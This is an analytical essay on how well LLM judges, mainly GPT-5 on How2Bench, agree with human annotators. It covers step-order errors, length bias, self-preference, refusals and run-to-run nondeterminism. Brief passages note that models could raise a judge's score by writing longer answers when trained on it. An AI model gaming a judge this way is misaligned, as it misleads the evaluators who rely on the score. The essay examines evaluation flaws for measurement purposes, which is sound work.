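Overlapping intervals do not prove that two judges are equally good, especially when both have scored the same procedures. In that case, only the procedures on which the judges differ help to compare them. The judge with the lowest agreement matched the majority on 13 fewer procedures than GPT-5. If the two gave different verdicts on 39 procedures and GPT-5 matched the majority on 26 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time between equally good judges. Even the widest gap among the five judges could therefore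 be only borderline statistically significant.

Smaller gaps are much less informative. If two judges are two points apart, one has matched the majority on four more procedures than the other. If their verdicts differ on 30 procedures, the split is 17 to 13, and 30 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

Detecting a real difference of two points would take many more labels. If the judges gave different verdicts on 15% of procedures, researchers would need to label about 2,900 procedures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $18 per procedure that Chang and colleagues paid, this would cost about $53,000.

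Chang and colleagues identified GPT-5 as the best of several judges and reported its accuracy on the same labels. This adds a small bias, because the top score probably reflects some chance on these 200 procedures as well as the quality of the judge. GPT-5's agreement with annotators will tend to be slightly lower on a new set.

When a newer model is better than the annotators, their errors can lower its agreement score. Suppose a recipe gives a dangerously low cooking temperature and all three annotators miss it, so the majority label is a pass. A judge that notices the temperature and fails the recipe loses a point, while a weaker judge that misses it gains one.

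By a rough calculation, if annotators made independent mistakes, disagreement on 20% of procedures would imply that each was wrong about 11% or 12% of the time. The majority would then be wrong on about 4% of procedures, or roughly seven of the 200, so a perfect judge would score about 96%. Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because all three annotators had the same training and lacked the same specialist knowledge. Mistakes they shared would not appear as disagreement, so the true limit could be considerably lower.

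GPT-5 may therefore have been right in some of its 34 disagreements with the majority. Calderon and colleagues point out that conventional agreement measures can show that a model matches people but not that it surpasses them. To compare a newer judge with GPT-5, researchers could ask experts to examine the procedures on which the two models disagree, without telling them which model gave which verdict. This would take less work than relabelling everything, because the procedures on which the models agree don't affect which one scores higher.

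### StepBench

Rahmani and colleagues repeated the design in October 2026 for StepBench, with procedures from wikiHow. Three annotators looked for critical failures in 200 generated plans, and the researchers compared GPT-5's judgments with the annotators' majority labels. They state that their leave-one-out figures exclude plans on which the other two annotators disagreed.

| | How2Everything | StepBench |
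|---|---|---|
| Procedures labelled | 200 | 200 |
| Alpha among the three annotators | 0.593 | 0.612 |
| Each annotator against the other two | 84.7–88.5% | 87.2–90.5% |
| GPT-5 against the human majority | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Human failures that GPT-5 caught (inferred) | 82 of 98 | 88 of 101 |
| Human passes that GPT-5 confirmed (inferred) | 84 of 102 | 83 of 99 |
| Cohen's kappa for GPT-5 (inferred) | 0.66 | 0.71 |

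The two studies gave similar results. In both, GPT-5's agreement was 1.7 points below that of the annotator with the lowest agreement, though GPT-5 was also scored on procedures that the human figures left out. Its score was 2.5 points higher on StepBench, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 7 points in either direction, so there is no good evidence that it judges wikiHow procedures more accurately. From the two studies together, it is fairly safe to say that GPT-5 agrees with trained annotators on a little over four fifths of everyday procedures.

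StepBench gave the writing models only the goal, while How2Everything also gives them a list of resources and the required number of steps. The new result therefore suggests that GPT-5's agreement with people does not depend on those controls. The reference procedures in StepBench are also shorter, with a median of four steps, so people and models have less to check, which might explain part of the slightly higher agreement.

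StepBench provides less independent support for the definition of a critical failure because its judge prompt repeats How2Score's definition, eight forms of failure and worked examples. If that rubric treats too many harmless departures as critical, a second group that learns it will not reveal the problem.

The references may also be flawed. Rahmani and colleagues reused the 200 procedures from an earlier check, in which three people compared the original wikiHow steps with a version edited by GPT-4.1. The annotators checked whether the edited version kept every necessary step, removed the unnecessary ones and put the rest in a logical order. A majority judged 81.5% of the edited versions correct, so 37 did not pass. Some of these may only contain an unnecessary step, but others may lack something essential.

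The annotators used the same references as GPT-5, so both might pass a generated plan that repeats a reference's omission. Measuring their agreement would not detect that fault.

Rahmani and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on writing plans but kept GPT-5 as their reference judge. StepBench therefore does not show whether newer models' judgments match those of human annotators more closely.

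### When only the averages match

*LabCompiler* takes a different approach to validation for laboratory protocols, using two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score several kinds of output, including repaired protocols and code for laboratory devices. In protocol repair, for example, a response received 2 points for fully correcting the error, 1 for partly correcting it, and 0 for leaving it in place or introducing a serious new one. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100.

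Eight biologists, each with three to five years of relevant experience, then checked a sample of 30% of the responses. Two of them independently scored each sampled response with the judges' rubric, without knowing which model had written it or what score the judges had given. Across the kinds of task, the differences between the experts' and the judges' average scores ranged from −1.6 to +1.8 points.

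The audit used specialist raters who did not know the judges' scores, and its sample covered every model and category. The results make it unlikely that the judges were much more generous or much stricter than biologists overall. However, the researchers do not report how often biologists and judges gave the same score to the same response, and close averages do not show this.

Comparing average scores can hide a judge's errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose experts give four repaired protocols scores of 2, 0, 2 and 0, and a judge gives them 0, 2, 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, or 50 on the converted scale, but the judge is wrong about every protocol. Real judges are unlikely to be this bad.

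The inferred table for GPT-5 shows a less extreme case. The human majority passed 102 of the 200 procedures (51%) and GPT-5 passed 100 (50%), yet they disagreed on 34. Measured against the human majority, GPT-5 wrongly passed 16 procedures and wrongly failed 18, so its errors nearly cancelled out in the pass rate. A judge that decided by coin toss would also pass about half of the procedures, but its kappa would be about zero.

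Errors that cancel out in the overall average can also distort comparisons between models. If a judge scores one model's protocols 5 points too high and another's 5 points too low, the overall average may be accurate while the gap between the two models is wrong by 10 points. *LabCompiler* reports the expert comparison for each kind of task but not for each model, so its figures do not rule this out.

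*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports agreement on a benchmark in which AI agents plan experiments, both for each agent model and for each trace, the record of an agent's work on one problem. When the researchers averaged the scores for each model, two experts' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.940, and the correlations between experts and judges were close to that. For individual traces, the correlation between experts was only 0.651, and the correlations between experts and judges were 0.590 and 0.723.

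Averaging many scores cancels out much of their random error. If the remaining errors do not favour particular models, a judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still rank models correctly. High agreement on averages can therefore support using a judge for a leaderboard, but it gives much less reason to trust the judge's score for a single recipe or laboratory protocol.

### Procedures that need expert knowledge

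Before the final annotation, Chang and colleagues removed procedures that required specialised knowledge. This was sensible because an ordinary Prolific participant could not reliably judge a method for copying DNA or cutting a textured band into metal on a lathe. However, How2Bench also covers specialist work in science, health, law and industry, so the 200 labelled procedures are not a representative sample of it, and GPT-5's 83.0% was measured on procedures that lay readers can follow.

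Agreement could be higher or lower on specialist procedures. GPT-5 may be better at chemistry than the annotators, but specialist instructions can fail because of one wrong quantity that looks reasonable to most readers. Only people who know the field can usefully label such cases.

In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared judges with experts on open-ended answers. For one data set, three biologists with doctorates graded each of 48 answers to questions about laboratory biology. Each answer had 1 to 22 items to check. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the same answers. In another test, three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays that writing experts had already scored.

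The RAND researchers used mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between a grader's scores and the expert scores. This avoids the main weakness of comparing average scores, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Their best judge, which received the complete rubric in a single prompt, was as accurate as the non-experts and sometimes more accurate.

The human comparison was a small pilot, and the judges were older models such as GPT-4.1. Even so, the result shows why agreement with non-experts is an unsuitable goal for technical material. A judge can match a research assistant and still make errors that a biologist would notice. For the specialist part of How2Bench, the judge should be compared with people who could carry out the procedure themselves.

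## Errors that a high agreement rate can hide

GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83% of the 200 procedures that annotators labelled for How2Everything. If its mistakes are spread evenly across all kinds of flaw, that figure is a fair guide to how it will judge any recipe or repair. If they cluster, the judge could reliably notice a missing ingredient but almost never notice that steps are in a dangerous order. Chang and colleagues do not break the agreement down by type of flaw, so most of the evidence on which flaws judges miss comes from other studies, in which researchers planted errors.

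### Steps in the wrong order

One How2Bench reference explains how to service a pedestrian turnstile. The first step is to cut off the power, and a later one is to replace damaged wires in the power circuit. Moving the first step to the end would keep every required step and its wording, but the reader would be handling live wires. Polishing the casing after cleaning the sensor window, instead of before, would make no difference. A judge has to know which steps depend on which to tell these two changes apart.

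Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, tested whether language models can do this for gastric bypass surgery. Two experienced surgeons wrote rules for each phase of the operation, covering which steps are required, which are optional and what order they must follow. The researchers built 191 sequences that follow the rules and 199 that break at least one. The published percentages imply that 71 of the 199 contain only order errors, 68 contain only content errors, such as a step that does not belong in the phase, and 60 contain both.

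Six models judged whether each sequence was valid. They received descriptions of the phases and steps but not the surgeons' rules, because the rules defined the correct answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Valid sequences accepted | Order errors caught | Content errors caught | Sequences with both caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
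| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 18.3% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5% | 11.3% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 38.0% | 91.2% | 93.3% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 80.3% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2% | 35.2% | 85.3% | 95.0% | 76% |
| Hulu-Med 32B (a medical model) | 99.0% | 8.5% | 58.8% | 75.0% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 had the best overall accuracy, which matched GPT-5's agreement rate on everyday procedures. But GPT-5.2 caught only 13 of the 71 order errors, compared with 66 of the 68 content errors.

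One of the errors ChatGPT missed was in the order of steps for a leak test. After joining the stomach to the intestine, the surgeon clamps the intestine, injects dye and looks for leaks at the join. In the faulty sequence, the surgeon injects the dye before clamping, so it can escape downstream and the test can't rule out a leak. ChatGPT approved the sequence because it contained all the required steps.

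Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught four fifths of the order errors but also rejected 38% of the valid sequences. A judge that rejected 38% of all sequences at random would catch only 38% of the order errors, so Claude was clearly responding to order as well as being strict. But a benchmark that relied on its judgments would still mark many valid sequences as wrong.

Comparing each sequence with a standard one did not solve the problem. Normalised edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, caught 87% of the order errors but accepted only 19% of the valid sequences. Relative order accuracy, the share of step pairs in the right order, accepted 93% of the valid sequences but caught only 11% of the order errors. With four steps, for example, swapping two neighbouring ones leaves five of the six pairs in the right order, so the faulty sequence scores 83% and passes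 the researchers' mark of 70%.

Surgery is very different from everyday advice, and How2Score judges have the advantage of a reference that lists the steps in a working order. But the reference doesn't include the reasons for that order, and under the How2Score prompt, judges are supposed to forgive harmless reordering while using little outside knowledge. GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.2, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be better at judging step order.

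The printed examples show only that How2Judge accepts harmless changes. In a procedure for stamping pictures in a Bible, all three models placed a protective mat under the page at the start, whereas the reference does this in its fifth step. How2Judge passed all three procedures, which seems right.

Chang and colleagues examined a small number of model outputs and found mostly omissions, missing or wrong quantities, unsafe actions and contradictions. They do not list steps in the wrong order. Such errors may be rare in generated procedures, but if the researchers started with failures that the judge had flagged, they would not have seen the ordering errors it missed. According to the earlier reconstruction, GPT-5 wrongly passed about 16 of the 200 labelled procedures. Its agreement rate would be the same even if all 16 had their steps in the wrong order.

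### Verdicts that should change but don't

Strictness makes it hard to interpret how many errors a judge catches, as Claude's results show. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, deal with this by measuring two things together. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and let x′ be an edited version of it:

S = probability that J(x′) = J(x), when the edit does not change the correct verdict

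R = probability that J(x′) ≠ J(x), when the edit does change the correct verdict

S is called invariance, and R is called sensitivity. In a recipe, replacing "cover the pot" with "put the lid on" should not change the verdict (invariance), but deleting a cooking time that the recipe depends on should change the verdict from pass to fail (sensitivity).

A judge that passes everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, because no edit changes its verdict. It would get a perfect score on tests that only reword or reformat answers. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1, so a high R is meaningless without a high S.

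Chen and colleagues measured both by having the judge decide whether sentences from scientific writing claimed more than their evidence supported. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one basin to all basins, and others made it more forceful by deleting a word such as "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, the level of formality or the order of clauses. Three people independently decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original evidence allowed, and the researchers kept 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

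Seven judges graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off that kept S, the share of harmless edits that left the verdict unchanged, at 0.90 or higher for every judge. On average, S was 0.945 and R, the share of meaningful changes that altered the verdict, was 0.319. The judges therefore responded to meaning to some extent, but they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered.

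The averages hide large differences between judges and between types of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an R of 0.561, while Llama 4 Scout, at 0.093, gave nearly the same answer every time. Across the seven judges, R was 0.445 for strengthening a word such as "some" to "all", but only 0.210 for removing a hedge. It was 0.379 for deleting the conditions under which a finding holds, which is perhaps the closest match to an omission in a procedure.

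These figures do not transfer directly to How2Score, whose judges look for failures in procedures rather than exaggeration in single sentences, and have a reference to compare with. A coarse grading scale can also hide a change that the judge noticed. The paper that reports these figures is also inconsistent, because its abstract reports an effect of asking models to be accurate that the main text lists as not measured. Its definitions are still sound, and researchers could apply them to how-to instructions fairly easily.

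A judge that always gives the same verdict can also score high on ordinary accuracy. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether answers met each of 653 requirements, allowing verdicts of "yes", "partial" or "no". The correct verdict was "yes" for 555 of them, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time. The best judge tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, and most scored below 85%.

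Accuracy is therefore a poor way to rank these judges. Lee and colleagues also used macro-F1, which scores each of the three verdicts separately and weights them equally. The constant judge would score about 0.31, and the real judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64. They did worst on partly met requirements, which they often accepted as fully met. A judge could make a similar error by accepting a recipe that mentions cooking but omits the time.

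GPT-5 could not have reached 83% agreement with the human labels on How2Everything by always giving the same answer, because those labels are split almost evenly. But a judge can still give the same answer almost every time for one kind of flaw, as GPT-5.2 did for order errors in surgery.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) introduced one error into each of a set of reports and working records from research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write up what they find. A judge scored the original and damaged versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best success rates were 46% for errors in reasoning, 55% for errors in using tools and 48% for errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so the low rates may be partly due to coarse scoring scales, which make ties more likely.

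Judges did better when they assessed one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37% to 56% for the working records and from 38% to 55% for the reports. This approach was less suitable for errors that depend on context, such as drifting off topic. The same limitation would apply to procedures, because cutting the turnstile's power looks correct on its own and is wrong only because of the steps before it. A judge that checks steps individually would still need to see the whole procedure.

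A useful test of How2Score would start with procedures that people agree are sound. Researchers could write two versions of each, one with harmless rewording and one with a planted error, then report S overall and R separately for omissions, wrong quantities and bad ordering. People would have to check the edits, because in the study by Chen and colleagues, 42 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict failed that check.

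### Longer answers

In the early experiments where wordier rewrites raised scores, Chang and colleagues tried not to add information. They do not report how large the effect was. They later analysed procedures from seven models with a logistic regression, which relates the chance of passing, p, to several properties at once:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁ × steps + b₂ × resources + b₃ × length + topic

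Here length is the generated procedure's token count as a percentage of the reference's, each topic has its own constant, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. Each extra percentage point of length multiplied the odds by about 1.015 (1.012 to 1.018 across the models). Ten extra points multiply the odds by 1.015¹⁰, or about 1.16, which would raise a 50% chance of passing to about 54%.

Chang and colleagues regard this as evidence that the judge favours wordiness, but the extra words may also add useful detail. For example, "Cook on low for 2–3 hours with the lid off" is a longer but better instruction than "cook until thick". The How2Score rules penalise severe vagueness, so even a perfect judge would pass somewhat longer procedures more often. The regression controls for the topic and the number of steps and resources, but not for the amount of useful detail.

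The rewriting experiments come closer to an answer, but only if the longer versions add no new content, which is hard to ensure. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad single sentences, it inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. For 67% of the sentences in one batch, the annotators' most common judgment was that the meaning had changed. Automatic checks for such phrases cut this share to 11%, but annotators still disagreed about the padded sentences too often for the researchers to use them.

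The association between length and score is large enough to affect comparisons. Between two successive checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, How2Score rose from 26.9 to 30.9, while the average procedure grew from 81 to 93 tokens. The references average 97 tokens, so relative length increased by about 13 percentage points. The overall regression predicts that this increase would raise the earlier score to about 31, which would account for the entire gain. The later checkpoint may still be better, since learning to include necessary details would also make its answers longer. The score alone cannot show whether the procedures improved or only became longer.

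Chang and colleagues therefore report average lengths beside the scores. Length matters even more when the score is used for training, because models can learn to raise the score by writing more.

A judge can agree with people and still be biased towards length, because people may share that bias. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and it reproduced 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. Anyone with the 200 How2Everything labels could run a similar check. If length alone predicted the human verdicts well, GPT-5's 83% agreement with them would be less impressive.

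### Favouring related models

A judge may also prefer text from its own model family, a tendency called self-preference. Chang and colleagues looked for it by having four judges (How2Judge, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) score the same procedures from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. The judges' absolute scores differed, but all four ranked the models in the same order.

This is a weak test for self-preference because the models' scores are far apart. How2Judge gave GPT-5 a score of 68.0, Claude 64.3 and Gemini 56.1. If the gaps were similar with the other judges, Gemini could add 5 points to its own score and still come last. Claude would need about 4 extra points to overtake GPT-5. GPT-5 is already first, so it could favour itself by any amount without changing the order. The result makes very large biases unlikely, and GPT-5's first place is reassuring because it held even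 with judges from rival companies. But a bias of 2 or 3 points could easily remain, which would be enough to reverse a close comparison.

The four judges are not fully independent either, because How2Judge learned from GPT-5's verdicts and may have inherited its preferences. How2Judge is also a further-trained version of Qwen 3, a model from Alibaba, and the check includes no Qwen procedures, so it can't show whether How2Judge favors Qwen models. Such a bias could affect the benchmark's comparison of Qwen3-32B, which scored 46.0, with the Olmo model of the same size, which scored 43.2.

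Scores that Chang and colleagues published for another purpose offer some evidence that How2Judge does not favour its own model family, Qwen. It scored two Qwen models 3.2 and 5.9 points higher than GPT-5 did, but it also scored an Olmo model 6.7 points higher. Three models are too few to be conclusive, but this comparison can reveal a small bias that a ranking could miss. The same calculation for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude would show whether each judge favours its own procedures, after allowing for how strict it is in general.

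### Refusals

For the PCR task, which was to explain how to copy a ring of DNA, GPT-5 declined to give experimental instructions and described the method in general terms. How2Judge listed three critical failures: the refusal, the missing heating program and the missing instructions for setting up the reaction.

A refusal counts as a critical failure because nobody can use it as instructions. Without this rule, a model could also preserve its score by declining every difficult request.

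Counting refusals as failures makes How2Score the percentage of requests for which a model supplies a procedure that passes. The score therefore depends on how often the model answers as well as how good its procedures are. If a model refuses a share r of requests and a share q of its answers to the rest pass, its score is (1 − r) × q. A model that refuses 5% of requests and passes on 70% of the rest scores 66.5%. Another that never refuses and passes on 67% scores higher, although its procedures are slightly worse.

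Chang and colleagues report occasional refusals, mainly from the most advanced models, but do not publish a rate for each model, so readers cannot tell how much of a low score comes from caution. Refusals could lower scores considerably in science or health even if their overall effect is small, because companies often train models to be careful with those subjects.

Some refusals are also correct. The researchers planned to remove regulated and high-risk activities before releasing the data, which should reduce how often a model loses points for sensible caution. Ordinary laboratory methods such as PCR would remain, and opinions differ on how careful a model should be with them.

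Counting refusals as failures also equates them with wrong procedures, although the two affect users very differently. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but following Gemini's apartment procedure may lead them to sell without the required wait and discover the mistake much later.

Refusals can make a judge look more accurate than it is, because an annotator and a judge will readily agree that a refusal is not a set of instructions, without examining any steps. The 200 labelled procedures probably include few refusals, because the researchers left out specialist tasks. In a set with more refusals, it would be more useful to measure agreement only on the answers that attempt the task.

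## Why a hosted judge changes its verdict from one run to the next

GPT-5's 83% agreement with human annotators comes from one set of verdicts on 200 procedures. If Chang and colleagues sent GPT-5 the same prompts again, some verdicts would probably change. Researchers usually try to prevent this by pinning the judge (requesting one fixed version of it) and setting its temperature to zero.

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next. Temperature controls how random the choice among those tokens is. At temperature 1, the software converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random with those probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text if the scores are exactly the same each time. On a provider's servers, the scores often differ from one run to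 the next.

### Rounding and near-ties

To compute a score, a computer adds up thousands of numbers and rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose that a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

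An error this small changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different computer set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so at temperature 0 the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how close the two leading tokens' scores must be for the model's preference to change. They ran a small Qwen model on texts one at a time and then in batches of 32, and found that its preferred next token changed at 62 of 32,640 points, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4% of points where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the texts one at a time again, nothing changed. They also compared number formats and found 320 changes with bfloat16, 45 with a more precise 16-bit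 format and none with 32-bit numbers.

A rate of 0.19% implies that the first changed token comes after about 500 tokens on average, and a judge's explanation can be longer than that. One change can also affect everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote with and without other requests in the batch. Many pairs matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

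Much of this variation is harmless rewording. But a How2Score judge writes out whether each possible problem is serious before it lists the critical failures. If a different word early in that explanation leads it to classify a vague cooking time as serious, the verdict changes from pass to fail.

### Other users' traffic

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that, for language models, the changing order of addition mostly does not come from differences in which of a graphics processor's (GPU's) parallel cores finishes first, though this is a popular explanation. When the researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical.

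According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is variation in batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the additions to suit the number of requests. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions even when the user's request is the same. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control.

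To test this, the researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After they installed routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, although it comes from one prompt and one model.

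Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the two leading scores at more than half of the points in texts of 256 tokens, but at none in texts of 512 tokens, because the software happened to use the same order of addition at that length. Someone who tested a judge only on prompts of such a length could wrongly conclude that it was perfectly repeatable.

### Expert routing and mixed hardware

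Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding error can change which experts the router selects, and this can lead to a larger error. *Variational Routing* (2026) reports that adding very little noise changed the selection in a 3-billion-parameter model, especially in certain layers.

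The evidence is too thin to say how much this adds in practice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one by sending the same prompt in five different batches. In the first test, the mixture-of-experts model gave four distinct answers and the ordinary model gave two. In repeat tests, the counts were two and one. The mixture-of-experts model was at least as variable each time.

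Providers may also run the same model on different kinds of GPU. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always at temperature 0. With 16-bit numbers (bfloat16), the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Models that write long chains of reasoning varied more than models that answer directly. With 32-bit numbers, the variation nearly disappeared.

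There may be other causes. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. The number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a Llama model on a local machine. A perfectly repeatable model would score between 0.03 and 0.05. The local model handled one request at a time on a single GPU, so neither changing batches nor mixed hardware explains its variation. The measure counts any change in wording, so it gives little indication of how often a verdict would change.

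### Temperature and seeds

Some judges cannot always be run at temperature 0. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) notes that the GPT models it tested, including GPT-5.4, accepted a temperature setting only with reasoning turned off. A researcher who wants one of these models to reason before judging has to accept the level of randomness the provider has chosen.

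Some APIs accept a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes only the draws. If a different batch size changes the probabilities slightly, the same draw can still select a different token.

Random sampling usually causes more variation than rounding does. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of 11 essay-scoring judges, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. One judge was fully repeatable at temperature 0.

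Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of one model's verdicts and 13.9% of the other's differed from that model's majority verdict on the pair. Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts more consistent, but some still changed. Some of these reversals may be due to answer order rather than chance, because Yagubyan varied the order between trials and judges often favour one position.

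Yagubyan calls this minority share a flip rate, but the term more often means the probability that two runs of the same judge on the same item give different verdicts. If 14% of the verdicts on an item go against the majority, for example, two runs picked at random disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). From here on, flip rate means the probability that two runs disagree.

### Four judges and ten runs

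*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of pinned judges at temperature 0. Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main judge and also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges scored stored answers from ten models on three benchmarks, and each judge scored every answer ten times.

On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the judge compared each model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and could choose either answer or a tie. That made 5,000 comparisons per run. AlpacaEval 2 works the same way with 805 prompts. On MT-Bench, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a flip meant a change in which of two models scored higher on a question.

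| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate, MT-Bench (first questions) | Run pairs with a different top 3, Arena-Hard | Run pairs with a different top 5, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% | 0% | 53% |

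The ranges depend on how one breaks exact ties between models.

Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, so all the flips came from the other 12.5%. On those items, an average of 39.6% of run pairs disagreed, which gives an overall flip rate of about 5% (12.5% × 39.6%). The verdicts on most of them were fairly evenly divided, and only 26% had a single dissenting run. The share of items with a flip would grow with more runs, because a rare change of verdict is more likely to appear in 20 runs than in 10. The flip rate doesn't tend to grow with more runs, so it is easier to compare between studies.

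Rankings were steadier than individual verdicts. The same model came first in every run of a given judge, and no model went from beating the GPT-4 baseline overall to losing to it. Gemini's top three and top five also contained the same models in every run. The Sonnet judges' top three and top five often changed because several models had nearly equal scores. Haiku's top five also changed often, even though its verdicts almost never did, because the models in fifth and sixth place were so close that a few flipped verdicts could swap them.

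Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to be better, for example because it was a newer or larger version. Twelve of these expectations held in all ten Gemini runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them.

All four judges in Ayyagari's study ran on Google's cloud platform, so the rates may differ elsewhere, and none was an OpenAI model. Ayyagari requested the judges by alias, a general name that a provider can redirect, instead of by a dated version. The platform reported the same version throughout, but other parts of the system could have changed. The study also did not isolate the causes of the flips, so rounding, batching and routing are plausible but untested explanations.

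The true flip rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not turn off caching, in which a server returns a stored answer instead of running the model again. If the platform cached Haiku's answers more often than the other models' answers, this could explain part of Haiku's consistency. Haiku was also consistent in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where it gave identical scores in three runs at temperature 0 for 94% of items. This is less consistent than Ayyagari's figures suggest, perhaps because numerical scores can differ in more ways than verdicts.

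Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and a larger one could make its verdicts either more or less stable. In an early trial, about 24% of its replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because they hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. Without such a format, a missing verdict can look like a changed verdict if a program records it as a failure.

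### How much flips change a score

The effect of flips on a benchmark score can be calculated. Suppose that a judge passes a certain procedure with probability p each time it runs. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), which is half of that. For n items with an average flip rate of f, the judge's randomness therefore gives the overall score a standard deviation of

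√(f / 2n)

If 5% of verdicts flip between two runs, the flips give the overall pass rate a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points on the 7,000 procedures in How2Bench and 1.1 points on a set of 200. The 5% is an assumption based on Gemini's pairwise verdicts, and the rate for pass-or-fail verdicts on procedures could be quite different.

The choice of items matters more. A benchmark is a sample of all the goals its makers could have included, and another sample would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how the sources combine: the total variance is the variance from the choice of questions plus the variance from running the same questions again. More runs reduce only the second part. For a pass rate near 50%, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

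| | 200 items | 7,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's randomness alone, one run | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Choice of items and judge together, one run | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| Choice of items and judge together, average of five runs | 3.4 | 0.57 |

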